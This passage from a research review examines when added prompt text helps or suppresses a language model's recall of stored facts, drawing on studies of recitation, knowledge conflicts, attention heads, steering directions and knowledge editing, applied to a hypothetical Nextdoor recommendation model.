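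On chains of six facts, the models scored 4% to 29% with the facts only in the prompt, 2% to 6% from memory alone, and 36% to 71% with both. If the two sources had succeeded independently, the best combined score would have been about 33%, so they seem to have reinforced each other.

There is a simpler explanation, though. Detkov and colleagues replaced all the names in the prompt-only test with invented ones so that memory couldn't help. The combined test used the real names, which may have made the chains easier to follow. Its prompt also stated the final fact, so the models could have copied the answer once they found the right chain.

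Long prompts could make two-hop questions even harder to answer. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu tested two-hop questions about birth years, again without written reasoning. Only the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens of text, began to show the ability to answer them. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that ability. A few retrieved posts could easily be that long.

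### Text the model writes for itself

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, proposed an early way to use a model's own writing as context. The model first recites a passage on the topic from memory, then answers the question. They compared this to a student who can't immediately name the tenth decimal of π but can recite the digits from the beginning and count. Reciting a passage is closer to pretraining than answering a question is, so it may better match how the model learned the fact.

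On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, recitation raised the share of exactly correct answers from 25.8% to 28.7% for Google's PaLM-62B and from 31.5% to 35.8% for OpenAI's Codex. Voting may account for some of the gain, because the recited answers came from a majority vote over 20 attempts and the direct answers came from a single attempt. The comparison on HotpotQA is fairer, because recitation and ordinary step-by-step reasoning both had 20 attempts. PaLM scored 26.5% with recitation, 23.7% with reasoning and 20.5% when it answered directly.

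All of these facts came from pretraining. The recited passage could also contain the answer, in which case the model did the difficult recall while writing the passage and then copied the answer from it. So recitation can help either because the fact is easier to state in a passage or because related facts make the answer easier to recall.

#### Related facts or extra computation?

Gekhman and colleagues studied factual priming with facts learned in pretraining. To check whether the extra computation that longer text allows could explain the benefit, they compared their lists of related facts with meaningless text of about the same length. The facts helped considerably more, so extra computation can't explain the whole benefit.

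In one example, Gemini-2.5-Flash was asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It answered incorrectly with no added context, and with filler it named the seventh king. With a list of facts about the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra. On one set of questions, the benefit of filler grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

The accuracy of the related facts also matters. On the same set of questions, the model answered 41.4% correctly when all the facts in its reasoning were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On another set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to more false statements, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Neighbors' posts can also be wrong, but this experiment covered only errors the model made itself.

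#### The same question with and without a passage

Calderon and colleagues came close to making the missing comparison for pretrained facts. They asked models the same question with and without the opening of the relevant Wikipedia article, which they cut off before the answer. One passage about the Scottish band Love and Money names three of its founders but stops before naming the bassist, Bobby Paterson.

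The published scores don't isolate the passage's effect, however, because completing the passage also counted as encoding the fact. GPT-5 reliably answered direct questions about 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. The passage seems to have brought out the other 17% or so, but that figure is probably too high because the test without the passage was stricter.

The passage may also have helped because the models had probably seen the same text in pretraining. Nextdoor's model mostly learned from questions and answers about posts, so a retrieved post wouldn't match its training text as closely.

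Models trained to reason used reasoning to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't state directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helped them recall answers rather than work them out. Asking Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, to think step by step made them more likely to get at least one of several attempts right but less likely to be right consistently.

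Simply telling a model to reason may therefore add little. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved the recall of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by only 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of questions. The paper also found that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can teach models to recall their stored knowledge better.

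#### Recalling newly trained facts

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, tested self-written context on facts that models had just learned. They invented a change to each of 1,000 real people, companies and other subjects, such as Volvo moving one of its cars to its own operating system. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on a mix of real news and invented articles about these changes. The models then had to pick the change reported in the articles from four options, either immediately or after writing down what they remembered.

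Li and Goyal also tried a new training method that placed a passage about the subject, written by the original model, before each article. The table shows the results for each kind of training. The false options were deliberately tempting, so untrained models could score below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Training | Llama, immediate | Llama, after writing | Mistral, immediate | Mistral, after writing |
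|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 21.9% | 16.1% | 26.4% |
| Articles | 20.0% | 41.5% | 17.4% | 34.5% |
| Articles and rewritten versions | 25.7% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 58.9% |
| Articles after self-written passages | 30.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 71.0% |

The untrained models are a control for how much writing first helps without the new facts. Writing first added 7.7 points for untrained Llama and 10.3 for untrained Mistral. It added 15 to 43 points for the trained models, which is 7 to 32 points more than for the untrained version of the same model. This difference is close to what $S$ measures, and it supports the idea that context can bring out newly trained facts.

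These results call for caution because the options included the right answer, so the models only had to recognize it. The experiment also did not test filler of equal length, so extra computation could explain part of the gain, especially if trained models benefit more from it. The largest gains came from the training method that most resembled the test, so those models may have become better at using their own writing.

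The written memories weren't very reliable either. Li and Goyal read 100 of them, all from questions the models got right. A quarter just repeated the options. When the models added details, the training articles supported only 58% of them.

In another part of the study, Li and Goyal told the models about a change and asked for details about it that the statement left out, such as when Volvo switched operating systems. The models had been newly trained on these details. With the new training method, Llama answered 52.5% of the questions correctly and Mistral 64.3%. But Li and Goyal didn't ask the same questions without the statement, so we can't tell whether the statement helped the models recall the details.

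Reasoning in writing didn't help when the question didn't lead the models to the right subject. In one invented story, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gave up all private sponsorship. When the researchers asked which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, a model listed the festival. They wrote 60 questions like this about changes that both models could identify in the multiple-choice test. Even after reasoning in writing, the trained models gave answers that reflected the new facts at most 3% of the time and the old facts about 80% of the time.

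Retrieved text might do better here because it can name a subject that the question doesn't. When the researchers put the correct articles in the prompt, 69.6% of answers reflected the new facts, but those articles stated the change. Testing with an article that mentions Baillie Gifford's link to the festival but not the change would show whether a reminder of the subject is enough to bring out the new fact, or whether it only makes the old one easier to recall.

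## When does context suppress or override what the weights hold?

Added text can stop a model from using a fact it states correctly without that text. This is most common when the text contradicts the fact, but it also happens when the text supplies half the answer or is irrelevant. Telling the model to rely on its own knowledge often restores the right answer, which shows that the fact is usually still in the weights.

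### Known facts, with and without added text

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called EchoQA to measure this effect. They asked each of six models about single facts and kept only the facts that the model got right. They then asked questions that required those facts, with text in the prompt that complemented, contradicted or was unrelated to the facts. Every question was multiple choice, with "unknown" as an option.

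For example, a model may have stored the fact that the earth is spherical. In a complementary text, Z-man was born on earth, and the question is about the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to combine the text with the stored fact. Even the most neutral instruction was to use both the text and the model's own knowledge.

The table shows how often the models answered "unknown" to science questions about invented organisms. In the last column, the instruction also said that the text was insufficient.

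| Model | No text | Text with all the facts | Complementary text | Complementary text, stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 65.78% | 20.63% | 46.12% | 35.43% |
| GPT-4o | 36.45% | 8.08% | 59.90% | 26.94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.12% | 12.52% | 76.13% | 68.28% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 23.89% | 0.08% | 62.72% | 23.88% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18.12% | 12.70% | 58.50% | 34.35% |
| Qwen 2-7B | 40.28% | 28.60% | 81.26% | 73.62% |

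The complementary text made every model except o1 more likely to answer "unknown". When the prompt also stated the facts the models already knew, they answered "unknown" much less often. So the models could usually do the reasoning when the prompt contained every fact they needed, but often failed to recall the missing fact from their weights.

The condition without text is an odd baseline, though, because a model can't have learned anything about an invented organism and "unknown" would be a fair answer. Some models apparently guessed from the organism's name, and part of the increase comes from these models no longer guessing. To see what went wrong, Cheng and colleagues read 200 of Llama 3.1-70B's answers to questions that it had got right without the text and wrong with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the text and the answer options and stated that it didn't have enough information.

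Irrelevant text is a cleaner test, because the model has already shown that it can answer the question. With one to four irrelevant documents in the prompt and a neutral instruction, GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 50.38% of one set of factual questions, and Llama 3.1-70B to 55.14%. With the same documents still in the prompt, telling the models to trust their own knowledge lowered these figures to 13.46% and 27.36%, and telling them to write down what they knew before answering lowered them to 0.53% and 2.33%. With such instructions, most of the models reached about 80% accuracy. Under the neutral instruction, o1 answered "unknown" only 6.12% of the time.

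Instructions helped less when the text contradicted the stored fact. Under the neutral instruction, few models other than o1 kept their own answer in more than 10% of cases. Telling models to trust themselves roughly doubled that share, and having them state their knowledge first raised it further. Even so, the share rarely exceeded 60% on scientific and factual questions. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B kept their own answer in up to about 80% of cases for the most popular subjects, nearly twice the share for the least popular ones.

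Cheng and colleagues suspect that instruction training is responsible, because it teaches models to answer either from a supplied text or from memory, and rarely from both. Nextdoor's training examples had a similar division. But all of EchoQA's facts came from pretraining. If fine-tuned facts behave the same way, contradictory posts should easily override what a model learned about a gardening business in San Mateo, because the subject is obscure.

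### Newer models

Newer models still defer to the prompt by default, but some are much better at ignoring it when told to. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions. In the first version, a false sentence came before each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In the second, the model answered the question without the false sentence, then saw it and answered again. The third used 100 of the questions and told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

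| Model | False sentence only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right without any text, so these figures include many questions they couldn't answer anyway. Accepting a document's answer is reasonable for a model that has no good answer of its own. But in another version, which reminded each model of its earlier answer within the same message, the models also gave the false answer to most of the questions they had first answered correctly: 98.2% for GPT-5.5, 93.2% for Claude and 56.6% for Llama.

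The subject's popularity mattered here too. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the best known. Jeripity Venkata used only contradictory text, so the study doesn't show whether newer models are better at completing a partial text from memory.

A persuasive passage can be harder to ignore than a bare sentence. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) chose questions on which a model held a consistent view, added a passage to the prompt, and told the model to answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 kept to its view 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, but only 33.7% when a plausible passage disagreed. When the researchers rewrote the disagreeing passage to be implausible, the figure rose to 71.8%. The plausible passages came from real sources that supported different answers, so the model's view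 wasn't always the only defensible one.

Different models and questions could explain the contrast with GPT-5.5's 6.1%, but other evidence also suggests that the quality of the passage matters. In *Memory vs. Context?*, replacing a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more probable in all 31 models. Neighbors' posts are usually fluent and plausible, so they probably resemble these passages more than bare false sentences.

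### Heads that read the prompt and heads that recall

Some attention heads contribute mostly when a model answers from the prompt, and others mostly when it answers from memory. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, separated the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. They used a method that works backward from the model's answer and divides the credit for it among the model's components. For each head, they compared the average credit in two situations:

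$$D_{\text{head}} = \text{credit for a false answer taken from text} - \text{credit for a true answer given without text}.$$

A head with an average credit of 0.9 in the first situation and 0.2 in the second would score 0.7, which suggests that it mainly processes the prompt. The researchers called the 100 highest-scoring of Llama's 1,024 heads "in-context heads" and the 100 lowest-scoring "parametric heads."

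Removing 20 in-context heads when the model had a text, or 20 parametric heads when it had none, lowered Llama's score for correct answers by 14% to 64%, depending on the test. Removing random heads made little difference. When the text was false, removing parametric heads slightly increased how often the model took its answer from the text, as we would expect if they had been supporting the stored answer. But removing in-context heads also hurt performance when there was no text, because some of them process the question itself, so one can't simply switch them off to protect the model's memory.

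Kahardipraja and colleagues divided the in-context heads further, into task heads, which respond to the question, and retrieval heads, which copy words from the text. They then manipulated each kind in Llama:

- **Task heads.** The researchers recorded these heads' outputs for a question, such as where someone was born, and inserted them into a prompt that contained another person's biography but no question. The model answered the missing question with a score of 94.75%, compared with 18.00% when they used random heads.
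- **Retrieval heads.** They hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and increased these heads' attention to it. The model copied the title with a score of 93.45%, compared with 15.94% for random heads.
- **Parametric heads.** They recorded these heads' outputs for a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about another. The model gave the first person's details with a score of 38.84%, compared with 6.68% for random heads.

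The result for parametric heads supports the idea that attention outputs can carry a stored fact into an answer. However, those outputs came from a run about the person whose details the model then gave. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary text can produce the same outputs for a fact the model would otherwise miss.

These heads may also help distinguish copying from recall. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the retrieval heads' outputs to predict whether an answer came from the text or the weights. Given one copied and one recalled answer, it would correctly identify the copied one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. They trained it on false texts, where the two sources give different answers. When a post and the weights agree, both could contribute to the answer, and the classifier might be less informative.

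### One direction that switches between sources

Whether a model follows its context or its stored knowledge can depend on a single number inside the model. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that contained a false claim, a question and an instruction either to follow the context or to ignore it. If the prompt contains "Paris is in England", the right answer to "Where is Paris?" is England when the instruction is to follow the context and France when it is to ignore it.

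They used activation patching to find where the instruction took effect. Replacing the attention outputs at the last position in layers 12 to 16 switched the model from one source to the other. The answer from the context only became prominent after layer 24, so the model seems to select a source before it retrieves that answer.

The researchers then looked for a direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that represents the choice. Let $h$ be the vector at the last position and $u$ a vector of length 1 in that direction. They replaced the part of $h$ that lies along $u$ with a fixed amount $s$:

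$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u + s\,u .$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $u$ is (1, 0), setting $s$ to 6 gives (6, 4) and setting it to −6 gives (−6, 4). The second number, which stands for everything else in the vector, doesn't change. In Llama, setting $s$ to 6 made the model follow the context and setting it to −6 made it use its stored knowledge, even after the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt.

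They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both settings. By this standard, the fine-tuned model scored 83% with the adjustment and 95% with written instructions. The same direction also worked in versions of Llama that had never trained on the task:

- The instruct model scored 73% with no examples in the prompt, far more than it achieved with written instructions.
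- The base model, which had no training in following instructions, did better with the adjustment and ten examples than with instructions and ten examples. Its score also exceeded the fine-tuned model's 83%.
- The base model scored 0% without examples, and the adjustment worked fairly poorly on a fine-tuned version of it.

The direction was therefore present before fine-tuning, at least in part. Versions of the model that separated the two instructions more widely along this direction tended to perform better on the task (correlation 0.908). Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

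This supports the view that context often suppresses a fact without damaging the model's memory of it. It doesn't directly support Nextdoor's claim, because the model is choosing between two available answers. Setting the direction to "stored knowledge" makes the model ignore the text, whereas surfacing a fact requires the text to help the model recall it.

### Heads that carry both signals

The division into two kinds of heads is not always stable. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head could favor the context in one prompt and the stored fact in another, which they call superposition. In Gemma-2b, removing one head raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.13 when the false claim was a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent paragraph supported the claim. Two of the four most influential heads reversed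 in this way.

Changes to several heads can also cancel out. With a coherent false paragraph in its context, Gemma gave the stored answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the head that most reduced this probability raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Changing an earlier head alters the input to later ones, so a head that lowered the probability in the original run may raise it in the altered run.

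JuICE ("Just Run Twice") is a method designed to deal with both problems. It uses four examples to identify a small number of attention heads whose adjustment helps across all types of conflict. It then runs the model once without changes and records the outputs of those heads. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of these outputs, with a positive or negative sign depending on the head. Because the adjustments all come from the unchanged first run, they don't depend on one another.

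The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of fact, where the right answer is the stored one.

| Model and method | No conflict | One false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2b, told to use its memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemma-2b, similar method with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2b, JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
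| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, told to use its memory | 82.5% | 55.0% | 19.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, similar method with one run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

With JuICE, both models did nearly as well with a misleading paragraph as with no misleading text. The facts were therefore still retrievable, even when the unchanged models almost never produced them. JuICE hardly improved accuracy when there was no conflict, so it mostly removed interference from the text and didn't make the facts much easier to recall. JuICE can also make models favor the context over what their weights hold. On five tests where the context was right, it raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% for Gemma and from 34.9% to 66.6% for Llama 2.

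*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that instruction training keeps the same heads for resolving conflicts but changes how much influence they have. The instruction-trained models rejected short false statements far more often than base models did. In other models, the effect of training has no consistent direction. In *Memory vs. Context?*, instruction training raised the share of memorized answers about capitals by 41.4 percentage points in the Ministral-3 family, while further training after pretraining lowered it by 10.0 points in Qwen3. Fine-tuning like Nextdoor's could therefore make a model rely either more or less on posts.

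### Does a larger context weight explain the override?

Context takes some attention away from the question. In a single head, this leaves the original attention output with a share of only $1-\lambda$. Whether the model still gives the stored answer also depends on what the context contributes.

Suppose the head's original output favors the stored answer over a rival by $m_h$, and attention to the context alone would favor it by $m_c$. A negative $m_c$ means that the context favors the rival. If later layers simply add up this support, the stored answer's lead in the new output is

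$$(1-\lambda)\,m_h + \lambda\,m_c .$$

Let $m_h$ be 3.

| Context | $m_c$ | λ | Stored answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weak support for the rival | −1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Strong support for the rival | −9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The model still gives the stored answer in the first two cases, although most of its attention goes to the context. It doesn't give the stored answer in the third case, where the context gets less than 1/3 of the attention.

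Dilution could still matter if other parts of the model favor a different response. For example, if they favor "unknown" by 1, the stored answer scores 3 − 1 = 2 points higher than "unknown" without any text, but 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points lower with the unrelated text. This could explain why irrelevant documents made Cheng and colleagues' models answer "unknown". It doesn't easily explain why telling the models to state what they knew first removed almost all of those answers. A few extra words shouldn't much reduce the documents' share of attention, so the instruction probably changed how the models used the information they had.

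Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a two-layer transformer that can both copy a word from its prompt and recall a stored fact. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the stored answer if

$$e^{C_2}\,C_4 > e^{C_1}\,C_3 .$$

Here $e^{C_1}$ and $e^{C_2}$ set the relative attention to the word in the context and to the subject of the stored fact. $C_3$ and $C_4$ measure how strongly the head turns each into support for an answer. If the context's word gets twice as much attention, but the subject gives three times as much support per unit of attention, the stored answer gets more total support, by a ratio of 3 to 2.

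Experiments with filler text also suggest that the amount of context is a poor predictor of whether it overrides the weights. *Memory vs. Context?* inserted filler between a false claim about a capital and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often lowered the share, by up to 28.2 percentage points in Qwen3 and 38.8 in Ministral-3.

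Even within the Pythia family, the effect depended on the filler's content. True statements about other countries' capitals made the false answer less common as the filler grew longer, and so did an encyclopedia description of the country that left out its capital. The description may have helped the models recall the true capital, or it may only have reduced the false claim's influence. The statements about other capitals had a similar effect without describing the country.

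But attention to particular words does matter. Farahani and colleagues gave models a false statement, then changed their internal vectors at the tokens of the false answer. This reduced attention to the false answer and increased attention to the subject of the question. On one set of questions, the share of correct answers from memory rose from nearly zero to 66% in Gemma2-2B, but only to 25% in the smaller OLMo-2-1B. The same change at the subject or the last token reduced copying of the false answer but didn't restore the stored one.

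Making a model copy from the context was easier than restoring recall. It took an adjustment only a tenth as large, worked at any of the three positions and did little harm to fluency, whereas restoring recall made the output much less fluent. The prompts included an instruction to copy any answer the models found in the context, which may have made copying especially hard to suppress. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence, in which the outcome depends on which tokens get attention and what the model does with them, rather than on the total share of attention that goes to the context.

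### When context should override the weights

Users often want the context to override what the weights hold, as when the posts corrected what Nextdoor's model had learned about the stolen puppy. A strong tendency to follow the prompt is useful in a system that supplies recent information, as long as the retrieved posts are accurate.

The same tendency makes the system easy to mislead. One possible defense is to prompt the model, as *FutureBench* (2026) does, to answer from its own knowledge and treat contradictory text as probably wrong. This might protect a correct fine-tuned fact from a mistaken neighbor, but it would also instruct Nextdoor's model to reject the news that the puppy was home. The model can't use an instruction that always favors one source to tell a correction from an error. It would need other evidence, such as the date of the post.

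Sun, Bai and Dredze found that having models explain their answers or repeat the context made them rely on the context more. This helped when the context was supposed to decide the answer but hurt when the model was supposed to use its own knowledge.

Models are also better at repeating a correction than at reasoning from it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested questions in which the prompt changed a premise. When the premise added new information, models scored between 60% and 75%, and fine-tuning raised this to about 90%. When the premise contradicted what they had learned, accuracy fell to around 50%, the baseline for the test, and fine-tuning helped only slightly. Minder and colleagues likewise found that models followed the context better when it stated the answer outright. If a post says that a San Mateo gardener has moved to another state,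 a model may report the move but still recommend that gardener for a job in San Mateo.

### Do edited facts survive added text?

Knowledge editing replaces one fact in a model with another by changing selected weights or adding a small component. This is a demanding test of whether newly taught facts survive in a longer prompt, because the model previously had a different answer. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) tested edited models in conversations about topics connected to the edited facts. In 38% of cases, the model first gave the new answer but later denied it and returned to the old one. In another 22%, it eventually rejected both answers.

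One model had been edited to say that Richard Dawkins wrote the novel *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's main profession, the model correctly said that he is a biologist, but its answers about who had written the book then became confused. His profession doesn't identify the original author, but bringing it up still weakened the edit. Related context can therefore bring out stored knowledge that competes with a new fact, which is a risk for any system that adds related posts to a prompt.

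*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem with text placed before the question. This text, especially words closely related to the fact, drew edited models away from the new answer and could make them revert to the original. The paper proposes varying the preceding text during editing and limiting how much the model's hidden states change from one text to another. This resembles Jang and colleagues' finding that facts became easier to retrieve when the context state varied during training.

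Whether context overrides an edited fact depends heavily on the model. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) tested edited facts by repeatedly challenging them in the prompt. On Llama2-7B, every editing method became much less reliable as the challenges continued. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, ROME and MEMIT, which directly modify MLP weights, remained almost as reliable as at the start. Fine-tuning with LoRA wasn't especially robust, so storing a fact in the weights doesn't by itself protect it from being overridden by the prompt.

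Edits made only in the prompt were also fragile in that study. *SAKE* (2025) found the same weakness when later text in the prompt cast doubt on the new fact or suggested that the old answer was correct. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), a survey of editing problems, reports that edited models revert more easily when the original fact is popular.

An old answer can return because editing doesn't necessarily erase it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that the original facts remain in the weights, but that the edit causes excessive attention, which keeps the model from producing them. Switching off a small set of weights recovered original facts, including some that the researchers hadn't used to choose those weights.

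*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) found that a series of edits also changed how models weighed external documents against their memory of facts that hadn't been edited. This could happen without a loss of accuracy, so an ordinary knowledge test could miss it.

Many of Nextdoor's facts should face less competition than these edits. A model that had never heard of a San Mateo gardening business has no older name for it to return to. Other responses may still compete with the new fact, such as telling the resident to search online or naming a related business that the posts mention. Studies of edits that replace well-known facts probably overstate the danger for new ones.

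One result from this research comes close to supporting Nextdoor's claim. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) studied models that had learned facts from longer passages. When given only the question, the models were worse at recalling facts from later in a passage. Putting the original preceding text before the question restored recall. The researchers conclude that training had tied each fact to the words before it, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models tied a person's employer to the preceding details in a biography.

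Context could plausibly bring out a fact learned in fine-tuning this way, but only if the text matches what came before the fact in training, and Nextdoor's model learned most of its facts from questions and answers. The preceding text might also contain clues that even a model that had never learned the passage could use to answer. A search that finds the original post would usually return the whole post, including the business name, which the model could then copy.
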